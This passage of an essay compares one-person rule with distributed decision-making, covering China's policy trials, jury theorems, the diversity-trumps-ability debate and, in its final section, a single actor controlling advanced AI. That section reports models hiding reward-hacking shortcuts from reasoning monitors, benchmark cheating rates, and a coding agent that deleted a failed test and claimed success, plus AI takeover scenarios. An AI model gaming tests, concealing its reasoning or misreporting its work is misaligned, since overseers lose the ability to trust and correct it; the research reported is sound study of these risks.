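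An example shows how these distortions add up. Suppose a policy raises income by 4 percent in rich counties and lowers it by 2 percent in poor ones, and a third of all counties are rich. Its average effect across all counties is zero. But if three-quarters of the trial sites are rich, the average gain in the trial is 2.5 percent. If extra spending adds another percentage point, the government sees a gain of 3.5 percent from a policy that lowers income in two-thirds of counties.

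The central government could correct for this if it knew how the sites differed, but it did so only partly. Wang and Yang looked at counties that received unexpected money from land sales during a trial, which could improve local results without making the policy any better. If the windfall doubled a county's land revenue, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to go nationwide. A policy was also more likely to go nationwide if a more ambitious leader happened to take over a trial site. After national adoption, the average effect of these policies on growth was 74 percent smaller in the remaining places than in the trial sites.

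The published version, Wang and Yang (2025), reports the same three problems: unrepresentative sites, efforts that the rest of the country did not repeat, and a central government that did not fully allow for either. Officials had falsified figures during the Great Leap, but none of these problems required that. The people who chose the sites and ran the trials stood to gain if the policy looked good, and the government judged the results of trials it had sponsored. An evaluator with no stake in the outcome could have insisted on randomly chosen sites and normal budgets.

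The trials may still have been worth running. Wang and Yang did not estimate how China would have done without them, and even a biased trial can reveal a disastrous policy before it is adopted nationwide. One long trial gave counties more control over their finances. It began in richer counties, which benefited, and later moved to poorer ones, which did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that extending it nationwide would have had no net effect, and the government ended the trial in 2015 without doing so. This is consistent with the central government having learned from testing the policy in more varied counties.

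Wang and Yang contrast China with the United States, where wealth plays a smaller part in which states lead in new policies. But party loyalties affect whose policies American states adopt, so they do not simply copy what works either. Independent centers remove the problem of a subordinate trying to please a superior, but they do not guarantee that anyone will read the evidence fairly.

### Local initiative in China before and after 2013

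China's local governments also start their own policies. Household farming, which replaced the collective farms after 1978, began this way before the central government promoted it nationwide. Chen, Li and Zhu (2024), in *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, found that the earliest adopters of such reforms were usually politically peripheral counties. They suggest that officials there could take more risks because the central government was not watching them closely.

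*Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million central and local government documents. Of the policies that city-level governments used between 2004 and 2020, 82 percent had started locally, and about three-quarters of those spread without any explicit action by the center. An autocracy can therefore have many active centers of decision, even if one party controls every official's career.

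Because of that control, leaders competing for the same promotions avoided adopting one another's policies, since doing so would give a rival credit. In a later summary of the research, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) give the example of car license plates, which Shanghai auctions and Beijing distributes by lottery. They also found that adoption of a policy fell by about 40 percent as soon as the official who had created it left office. Rivals tended to govern economically similar places, so this reluctance was often strongest between the officials who had the most to learn from each other.

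In 2013, China's central government began rewarding officials for carrying out its orders quickly and stopped rewarding them for new ideas. The share of centrally promoted policies in local use rose by 30 to 40 percent. A typical central policy spread to nearly three times as many cities, and local governments became about twice as likely to repeat the central wording. This removed some of the rivalry, because following Beijing's orders gives no credit to a competitor, but a mistake in a central policy would also affect more places at once.

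To estimate the net effect, Luo and colleagues measured how well policies supporting particular industries suited each city, based on its existing supply chains and where private firms had already been investing. Centrally promoted policies were 18 to 22 percent less well matched. Central orders to build wind farms, for example, reached provinces with little wind. Poorly matched policies did less for output, exports and patents. The researchers estimated that the costs of centralizing were more than four times the benefits, and that it reduced output by about 400 billion yuan a year.

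That ratio is a rough calculation for one kind of policy. It leaves out other aims, such as national security, for which the central government may have knowingly accepted lower output. The finding that central policies fitted local conditions less well is more certain than the exact size of the loss.

The change in 2013 also supports Sah and Stiglitz's warning that competing units behave independently only if the authority above them is committed to leaving them alone. Beijing reduced local experimentation just by changing which officials it promoted, without abolishing any local government.

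## Whether diverse groups judge better than the best individual

Independent centers cannot each act separately on a decision such as whether their country should go to war. Sharing power over such a decision means combining several people's judgments, and the combined judgment may be better or worse than that of the ablest person in the group.

The best-known result in favor of groups comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, his theorem covers majority votes between two options and assumes that voters are competent and err independently. If each voter is right with probability p, the majority of three voters is right with probability:

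p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. If p is 60 percent, the total is 64.8 percent. Small committees that approve projects by majority vote benefit in the same way, and the benefit grows with the number of voters.

| Voters | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Each right 60% of the time, but half the time all follow one source | Each right 40% of the time, independently |
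|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 62.4% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 67.7% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 78.9% | 2.1% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | nearly 80% | nearly 0% |

If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, perhaps because most people share a misconception, adding voters makes the majority almost certain to be wrong.

Shared sources do less damage, but they limit how accurate a crowd can be. In the table's third column, voters judge separately half the time. The other half, they all follow one source, such as a newspaper, that is right 60 percent of the time. A crowd of any size is then right at most 80 percent of the time, so an expert who is right 85 percent of the time beats it. If the voters always judged separately, 101 of them would beat an expert who is right 95 percent of the time.

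The philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated". They prove a weaker theorem from more defensible assumptions, in which large crowds make mistakes but still do better than small groups. In a later handbook chapter, *Jury Theorems*, they also see a basic tension between independence and competence. For example, people often become more competent by reading the same good evidence, but then they share any mistakes in it.

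### Averaging guesses

Many judgments are about quantities, such as how much grain a province will harvest. The social scientist Scott Page sums up the effect of averaging people's guesses as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity" (Page (2016), in *Diversity Bonuses*). Written out in full:

squared error of the average guess = average squared error of the guesses − variance of the guesses

Suppose the truth is 10 and three people guess 6, 12 and 15. The average guess is 11, which has a squared error of 1. The three guesses have squared errors of 16, 4 and 25, which average 15. Their squared distances from 11 are 25, 1 and 16, which average 14. The equation gives 1 = 15 − 14.

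For any set of guesses, the average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of the group's average guess plus the average squared difference between each guess and that average. This is because each person's error is the difference between their guess and the group's average plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring each sum produces a cross term, but the cross terms cancel across the group because the differences from the average add up to zero.

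The average guess therefore always does at least as well as the typical member, but it does not always beat the best one. It does in the example, because the best guess, 12, has a squared error of 4 and the average has a squared error of 1. If the truth were 12, the equation would still give 1 = 15 − 14, but the person who guessed 12 would be exactly right and averaging would make the answer worse. A group that could reliably identify that person beforehand would do better to use her guess alone.

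Adding variety doesn't always help either. If the second person guesses 24 instead of 12 when the truth is 10, the variance rises from 14 to 54, but the average squared error rises from 15 to 79, so the group's squared error rises from 1 to 25. The mathematician Álvaro Romaniega objects in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the equation. Changing the spread of guesses normally changes their accuracy too.

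Averaging cancels errors only if some estimates are too high and others are too low. In 1958, Chinese provinces sent Beijing inflated harvest reports, and the average of those reports would still have been far too high, no matter how many provinces Beijing had asked.

### "Diversity trumps ability"

When a problem has many possible solutions, people can also build on one another's work. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that a randomly chosen group may do better on such problems than a group of the most able individuals.

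In a small example adapted from Romaniega's paper, four possible solutions, a, b, c and d, are worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Three people each start from some solution and either improve it or get stuck.

| Starting solution | Ann ends at | Ben ends at | Cara ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | a | b |
| b | b | c | b |
| c | d | c | c |
| d | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

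Ann is the best individual, but she and Ben always reach d if they take turns, because Ann gets from a to b, Ben from b to c, and Ann from c to d. Ben and Cara together also do better than Ann alone, averaging 0.81. How much someone adds to a group depends on who is already in it. Cara is as able as Ben, but she adds nothing to Ann's work because she gets stuck wherever Ann does.

Hong and Page tested the idea in a computer simulation:

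1. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100.
2. Each "problem solver" was a short program with an ordered list of three different jumps, each of 1 to 12 steps. There are 1,320 such lists.
3. From a starting point, a solver looked ahead by its first jump and moved there if the value was higher. It then tried its other jumps in turn, and stopped when none of the three led anywhere better.
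4. A solver's score was the average value of the points where it stopped, over all possible starting points.
5. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped, and the group finished only when no member could improve the result.

In one typical run, individual scores ranged only from 84.3 to 87.3. The ten best solvers averaged 87.1 when working alone, and ten random ones averaged 85.6. But as groups, the best ten scored 93.2 and the random ten scored 94.7. Over 50 runs, the groups of best solvers averaged 92.56 and the random groups averaged 94.53. The best solvers tended to have similar jumps, so they got stuck at the same points. The random group's lead shrank to less than a point in groups of twenty, and grew to about two and a half points when jumps could be up to 20 steps long.

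Hong and Page also proved that, under four assumptions, there are group sizes at which a randomly drawn group beats a group of the best individuals from a larger random draw. The assumptions are that solvers never make a solution worse, that none always finds the best solution, that whenever one is stuck another can make progress, and that one solver is better than all the rest.

### Thompson's critique and the replies

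The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The error is that a solver can meet the theorem's condition for progress by moving between equally good solutions, which improves nothing. Assuming that no two solutions are equally good fixes this.

Thompson considers the corrected theorem trivial and shows why by imagining six solvers, one for each face of a die. Rolling the die 50 times gives a random group that almost certainly contains all six. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the 50 best solvers almost certainly gives 50 copies of the single best one. By assumption, all six together always find the best solution, while the best solver alone sometimes fails. Its copies fail in the same places, so the random group wins. But an employer choosing among six applicants cannot hire 50 copies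 of one applicant, and 50 similar people would not all get stuck at exactly the same point.

This objection does not affect the simulation, which has no such copies. Thompson reproduced its results but disputed the explanation. When she chose groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew. She added that one could call the same measure "hostility" and conclude that hostile teams work best.

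Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replied that Thompson's criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and that she had misunderstood how social scientists use mathematics, though he found her discussion of randomness valuable. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, gave a more specific answer. Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares lists position by position, so it treats the jumps 1, 2, 3 and the jumps 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although solvers using them can reach much the same places. Grim and colleagues instead built groups that covered as many different jumps as possible. These groups did significantly better than random ones, so variety does seem to explain the result if it is measured properly.

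Grim and colleagues also repeated the original comparison with groups of nine. The random group beat the group of best solvers in 97.6 percent of 1,000 runs, with an average score of 94.82 against 92.53. But they found a more serious problem, which is that the "best" solvers were mostly lucky rather than able. Every point's value was random, so jumps that worked well on one circle worked no better than others on the next. An expert, by contrast, should do well on new problems of the same type.

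They therefore made the circles smoother, by setting random values only at some points and drawing straight lines between them. Skill then carried over from one problem to another. Once the random points were more than about four steps apart on average, groups of the best solvers did slightly better than random groups. At an average of six steps, for example, they scored 0.760 against 0.756. Random groups regained the lead on fairly smooth circles when solvers could choose from a much wider range of jumps.

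The simulation's random groups win most clearly on problems where nobody has lasting expertise, so it does not show that ordinary people outperform experts. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) go further in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluding from their own replication that the models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

A more modest claim survives: the best individuals don't always make the best team. Mayo-Wilson contrasts this with picking runners for a relay race, where a coach should choose the fastest because their times add up and a runner's value does not depend on the others. Solving a problem is often different, because a second person with the same method may contribute nothing. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem does not literally apply to realistic cases but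 defends the "baton-passing" it describes, in which one person carries on where another got stuck.

### Experiments on influence and discussion

In the simulations, people pass on every improvement and recognize a better solution when they see one. People in real groups influence one another in ways that have little to do with the truth.

Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich questions about geography and crime statistics, and paid them for accuracy. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Some saw no one else's answers, some saw the group's average, and some saw everyone's answers. When students saw information about others' answers, their answers moved closer together and they grew more confident, but their collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate.

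Page's equation shows how this can happen. If the people who guessed 6, 12 and 15 each move halfway toward their average of 11, they end up at 8.5, 11.5 and 13. The average squared error of the individuals falls from 15 to 4.5, but the variance of their guesses falls by the same amount, from 14 to 3.5. The group's average is still 11, with a squared error of 1. An observer who sees only the final guesses might think the group has become much more reliable.

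Becker and colleagues (2017) found that influence can make a group more accurate, depending on who influences whom. They had 1,360 people make numerical estimates online, in groups of 40, and let most of them revise their answers after seeing other people's. In some groups, everyone had the same number of contacts. In others, one central person influenced everybody else. The groups with equal contacts became more accurate because people whose first guess was good tended to change it less, which pulled the others toward the truth. The centralized groups moved toward the central person's guess and improved only if that was in the right direction.

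For example, suppose the truth is 10 and the guesses are 9, 14 and 16, with an average of 13. If the person who guessed 9 keeps that guess and the others move halfway to the average, the new average is about 12.3. If the others instead move halfway toward a leader who guessed 16, the average rises to 14.5. If the leader is the one who guessed 9, it falls to 11. A central figure makes the group's accuracy depend heavily on one person's judgment, much as Sah argued about concentrated authority in general.

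The two experiments do not flatly contradict each other, because Lorenz and colleagues had only a dozen groups and could easily have missed a modest improvement. Both experiments used questions with known answers, and participants had no reason to fear the person at the center.

Discussion can fail even when the group as a whole has all the evidence it needs. In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Duijf models groups whose members draw on partly overlapping sources, and distinguishes sharing opinions from sharing evidence. Suppose three members have all read the same two misleading reports, and each has also read one accurate report that the others have not seen. Each member has more misleading reports than accurate ones, so they would vote unanimously for the wrong answer. If they pool their evidence, they have three accurate reports and two misleading ones. But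 if they count a report again each time somebody mentions it, they count six misleading reports and only three accurate ones.

Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. In the first well-known experiment, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 percent of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers split his good points among the members, so that nobody could see his full advantage, only 18 percent did. A meta-analysis of 65 studies covering 3,189 groups (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. In discussion, groups with a hidden profile mentioned far more of what everyone already knew than of what only one member knew.

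These failures weaken the case for committees, but a single decision-maker faces the same problem. The relevant facts are scattered among subordinates, who must decide which ones to mention, and those who expect punishment have an extra reason to keep quiet.

### Diversity of method and diversity of background

Page's equation and the Hong–Page simulation are about differences in what people know and how they work. Hong and Page use "functional diversity" for differences in how people represent and solve problems, and "identity diversity" for differences in characteristics such as ethnicity and cultural identity. The two may occur together, since people with different lives often notice different things. But people of different ethnicities may share a method if they trained at the same school, and people from one town may use different methods. Hong and Page also warn that groups with varied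 identities often have more conflict, more trouble communicating and less trust.

Studies of actual teams find that diversity has small effects on performance, some positive and some negative. Bell and colleagues (2011) combined earlier results and found that teams with varied professional backgrounds performed slightly better, while teams that varied by race or sex performed slightly worse. Wallrich and colleagues (2024) covered much more of the research, with 2,638 estimates from 615 reports. They found that demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity all had very small positive correlations with performance, on average below 0.1. A correlation of 0.1 means that diversity accounts for 1 percent of the variation in performance between teams.

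The links were stronger for complex or creative tasks, and in countries where people are less willing to accept large differences in power. The difference between countries is consistent with the idea that diversity helps only when junior members feel able to disagree. It is weak evidence for that idea, because such countries differ in many other ways and most of these studies did not assign people to teams at random. Conflict within teams may also cancel out gains from extra information, leaving averages near zero.

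Choosing advisers for their visible characteristics does not reliably produce independent judgments. None of this is evidence for or against equal political rights, because people may deserve a vote whether or not their presence makes decisions more accurate.

### From guessing tasks to political decisions

The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses the Hong–Page result to argue that democracies make better decisions than experts. Landemore (2013) defines cognitive diversity as variety in how people see the world, interpret problems and work out solutions. She then argues that the simplest way to include more ways of thinking is to include more people, and that a random sample is the next best option if not everyone can take part. democracy.community reports that her recent book makes this argument for citizens' assemblies chosen by lottery.

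Romaniega objects that the Hong–Page theorem's conditions do not hold in politics, and that Landemore's claim about numbers, properly applied, would support rule by the more knowledgeable. Duijf adds that the Hong–Page model does not work for choices between two options, such as whether to approve a drug. With only two options, anyone who can improve on the worse one has already found the better one, so a second person has nothing to add. For yes-or-no questions, the case for large groups must rely on jury theorems, which require independent and reasonably competent voters.

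Landemore has since qualified her position. *Revisiting Plato's Cave* (Landemore and Sakai, 2024) reviews the research that followed Hong and Page and concludes that this work generally supports the case for inclusion but also supports bringing experts back in some contexts. This fits Grim and colleagues' finding that the value of expertise depends on whether skill carries over from one problem to the next.

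A forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies offers evidence closer to politics. Volunteers estimated the probability of real events, such as whether a particular leader would lose office by a certain date. Mellers and colleagues (2014) assigned them at random to work alone or in teams, and the teams were more accurate. When the organizers put the most accurate forecasters from the first year together in elite teams, these teams did even better. Pooling judgments and selecting people for ability both helped, and forecasting skill lasted from one year to the next. The organizers could identify the best forecasters because they scored hundreds of predictions against what happened, which few governments do for their advisers.

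Forecasting an event is easier than deciding what to do about it, because everyone can eventually agree on whose forecast was right. Suppose Ben and Cara are officials in a group, and Cara ranks solution b above c because c would hurt her region. If Ben moves the group from b to c, she will try to move it back. The search for better solutions then stalls, although nobody has made a factual mistake. Barrett thinks baton-passing can also work in bargaining between people with different values, but it would have to produce proposals that each side prefers to the current one, and on many issues there may be no such proposals.

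Different aims also give people a reason to misreport what they think. Suppose three ministers believe the right budget for a program is 6, 12 and 15 million dollars, and the government adopts the average of their answers. If they all answer honestly, the budget is 11 million. But the third minister can get the 15 million she wants by asking for 27 million, because (6 + 12 + 27) / 3 = 15. If the government adopts the middle answer instead, she gains nothing by exaggerating, since the budget is 12 million whether she asks for 15 or 27. However, a middle answer exists only if the options fall along a single line, and ministers can still slant the evidence they present before anyone answers.

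A single ruler could also benefit from pooling judgments without sharing power. The ruler could collect written estimates from many advisers before they talk to one another, then average them. This would avoid some of the failures of open discussion. However, the advisers must be willing to write down unwelcome estimates, and the ruler must be willing to act on them. After Peng Dehuai's fall in 1959, few Chinese officials would have risked giving an honest estimate, and no one could have made Mao follow it.

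## What the evidence says about one actor controlling advanced AI

An AI adviser wouldn't risk its career or a labor camp by reporting bad news, so a ruler who relied on AI systems instead of officials might hear the kind of news that Mao's officials hid from him. If AI fixes the weaknesses of one-person rule, the history of dictatorships is a poor guide to how a single controller of advanced AI would perform. But AI could fix one weakness and make another worse, so each needs to be examined separately.

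### Whether AI systems would report honestly

Developers train AI systems by rewarding some outputs and penalizing others. Although AI systems do not fear punishment as officials do, this training can reproduce the dictator's dilemma, in which punishing unwelcome speech makes the remaining speech worthless as evidence of what people think.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

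*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features typical of shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions. If those features are a fair guide, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. An overseer who counted only mentions would have thought cheating had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

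A ruler who controls advanced AI could avoid this mistake more easily than Mao could have. Google, for example, does not deliberately penalize what its models write in their reasoning. A ruler could also ask the AI the same question a thousand times in different words, or test it on questions with known answers.

Some of the newest models also cheat very little. The AI safety firm Gray Swan gave each model 25 scenarios in which a shortcut could fool the scoring, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley 2026) also reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, are far less likely to cheat.

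*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. An AI adviser that seriously misled its ruler 2 percent of the time would still do so far less often than Chinese officials did in 1958.

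However, a ruler can test an AI adviser only on questions that someone can already answer, and people may not learn whether a new AI system is safe until after they release it. The ruler also decides what the training rewards, so one who dislikes contradiction could train an adviser to agree with him, and might get more complete agreement than any purge could produce. Honest reports are also not enough if the ruler rejects them, as Mao rejected Peng Dehuai's letter. AI would therefore probably help mainly rulers who want the truth.

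### Many AI advisers, few independent opinions

A careful ruler could consult dozens of AI systems from different companies and follow the majority. As with human voters, this helps much less if the systems tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

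Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If N judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent votes:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

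Nine AI models acting as judges, with a correlation of 0.39, are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Kohli estimates that human panels of about the same size were worth four to six. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the panel's worth above 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes. The same arithmetic limits how much additional decision-makers can stabilize a country's growth.

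*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but majority voting often failed to select it.

| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model | Majority vote if errors were independent |
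|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Relations between sentences, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% | not estimated |

The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to the panels, because a ruler could not tell which model was best without the correct answers.

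In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, which is more than twice as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. No method of voting or choosing among the models' answers could have solved those problems. The estimate is imprecise because 17 is a small number, and Chen's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3 to 8 percent. Newer models will miss fewer problems, but Kim and colleagues' finding suggests that they may still miss many of the same ones.

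Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared panels chosen this way with equally capable panels, and the varied panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. The largest reduction was on a very hard exam. For every hundred questions on that exam, the varied panels gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers, but they also gave 1.2 fewer right answers and left 5.5 more questions unanswered.

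Shared errors also weaken the case for having several controllers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3 percent would have received no interview. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 percent received none. Governments that relied on similar models could likewise all make the same mistake, leaving none as a backup.

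### Officials and soldiers who could refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Khrushchev's colleagues could remove him in 1964 because enough officials were willing to obey them instead. A ruler whose administration and army consisted of AI systems would not depend on people to carry out orders.

Forethought describes how one actor might come to control advanced AI. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose instructions it will follow, and an AGI built by a private company would by default follow the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. If the system then improved itself quickly enough, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other military power. Forethought calls this scenario speculative because it depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts and how few organizations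 share in it.

One argument for such a ruler is that human subordinates often make errors worse, as Chinese officials did during the famine, while AI administrators need not share their fears or ambitions. Developers could also train AI administrators to refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than soldiers do.

But whoever controls the training can remove that refusal, unless someone else has to approve the change. Copies of one AI system would also carry out a mistaken order in much the same way everywhere. During China's famine, the death rate was far lower in Shaanxi than in Anhui, partly because provincial leaders applied the same national policies differently. Under uniform administration, every province might have fared as well as Shaanxi or as badly as Anhui.

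Palladium argues that even a superintelligent dictator would eventually lose touch with the system beneath him as it adapted to evade him. But AI systems that escaped a ruler's control would not necessarily correct his mistakes, and might make worse ones.

The most serious danger AI would add to one-person rule is probably the loss of human subordinates. Accurate reports and good advice can prevent an error only if someone with the power to act accepts them. Slower economic growth under personalist rulers also suggests that a ruler does less damage when insiders can restrain him, and automation could remove that restraint.

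### Nothing to compare with

In the Gray Swan tests, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google can see that other companies have built models that rarely cheat. A sole developer with a model like Gemini 3.8 Flash would have no such comparison and might conclude that capable AI just cheats a lot.

Rival developers also have reasons to look for these differences. Forethought points out that competition can encourage them to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research to look responsible. It can also lead them to build safer products, if customers want such products and can tell which ones are safer.

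A single project could run competing teams, keep older models for comparison and publish results that rival companies would keep secret. But China's policy trials showed that subordinates who owe their careers to one authority do not behave like independent rivals. Forethought says that teams inside a single project might still race one another. It also says that any markets or checks inside a monopoly would exist by policy, so its leaders could abolish them more easily than they could abolish a real competitor.

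However, universities or evaluators with access to a single project's models could provide some of the comparison that competitors would, without building equally dangerous systems.

### The case for a single controller

Pluralistic governance mostly corrects errors after they happen, which does not help if the first serious error cannot be undone. A single controller could therefore be safer than a group of rivals, even if it learned more slowly, provided it took fewer irreversible steps.

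Bostrom (2019) makes the most general argument of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

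- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially when they involve vital national security interests.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

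Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Because threats of punishment would not deter them, states would have to watch everyone closely enough to intercept them. Bostrom estimates that if constant surveillance cost about 140 dollars per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world income.

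In another example, a new weapon gives states a strong incentive to strike first, although all of them would be better off if none did. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might create this situation. An effective world authority could ban the weapon and inspect every country, which separate governments may not manage in time. The nuclear powers faced the danger of annihilation for decades and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars by scrapping most of their weapons, but they achieved only limited disarmament.

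The same reasoning applies to AI projects. Each additional project that can build a dangerous system adds another chance that someone will misjudge the risk and build it. This unilateralist's curse adds to the danger of racing, and a sole controller would face neither problem.

Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. He also warns that global governance could create a "single point of failure". A world government captured by a harmful ideology or interest group might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. Universal surveillance could also protect a despotic regime from rebellion.

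Bostrom's argument implies that the world would need to be able to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and settle disputes that could otherwise devastate civilization. It would not need one authority over farming, science or most uses of AI. However, Bostrom accepts that, as far as this hypothesis is concerned, a single superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough, so even this narrow power could belong to only one actor.

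A single project would not always bring these benefits. Merging the Western projects would leave China's in place, and Forethought thinks that regulation could reduce racing among several Western projects without a merger. Combining their computing power might increase their lead over China, but a large project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. Thieves would have fewer security systems to break into, and the project would have more money to protect them, but it would also attract more determined attacks. Only a worldwide monopoly would bring the full benefit, and it would also remove the last outside check on the project.

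### Twenty irreversible decisions

Suppose that each actor with advanced AI has to make 20 decisions in which an error would be catastrophic and final. If n actors each err with probability q on every decision, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − q)²⁰ⁿ

In this example, an unchecked actor errs 2 percent of the time. Outside checks prevent 70 percent of its errors, which lowers its error rate to 0.6 percent. The numbers are invented to show how the arrangements differ.

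| Arrangement | Error rate per decision | Total decisions | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unchecked actor | 2% | 20 | 33% |
| One checked actor | 0.6% | 20 | 11% |
| Three checked actors, each able to cause the harm alone | 0.6% | 60 | 30% |
| Five checked actors, each able to cause the harm alone | 0.6% | 100 | 45% |
| Five unchecked actors, each able to cause the harm alone | 2% | 100 | 87% |

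Checks on a single actor reduce the risk of an irreversible error, but increasing the number of actors raises it. Checks cut the single actor's risk by two-thirds, yet five equally well-checked actors together carry a higher risk than one unchecked actor.

Several things could change the comparison. If racing raised the five actors' error rate from 0.6 to 1 percent, their combined risk would be 63 percent. If the rate stayed at 0.6 percent but all five made the same errors on the same occasions, the risk would be 11 percent. Rivals might also stop one another's mistakes before the damage became final. At the 0.6 percent rate, stopping half of them would bring the risk to 26 percent, and the rivals would have to stop about four-fifths to match a single checked actor.

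The checks may also depend on having rivals, because a monopoly might ignore its overseers once nobody could compete with it or expose it. If so, one checked actor is not a realistic option, and the choice is between one unchecked actor at 33 percent and, for example, three checked ones at 30 percent. Much of the disagreement about centralizing AI is therefore about whether a monopoly would stay under control.

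### Designs between one controller and many

Several actors can share one decision instead of each making it alone. Suppose five governments control one project and decide by majority vote, so a wrong decision requires at least three to err at once. If each errs independently 2 percent of the time, the risk of at least one wrong decision in 20 is below 0.2 percent. But if a quarter of each government's errors are shared by all five, perhaps because they all consult similar AI models, the risk rises to about 10 percent, only slightly lower than with one actor that has good outside checks. The arrangement also fails if one government can take control of the system and act alone.

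Forethought prefers a project run by several democratic governments, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. Their votes would be weighted, because if each country had one vote, a person in any of about a hundred small countries would have at least a hundred times the voting power of an American. The weights would also be fixed, so that a country couldn't gain votes by rapidly increasing its population, possibly with digital citizens.

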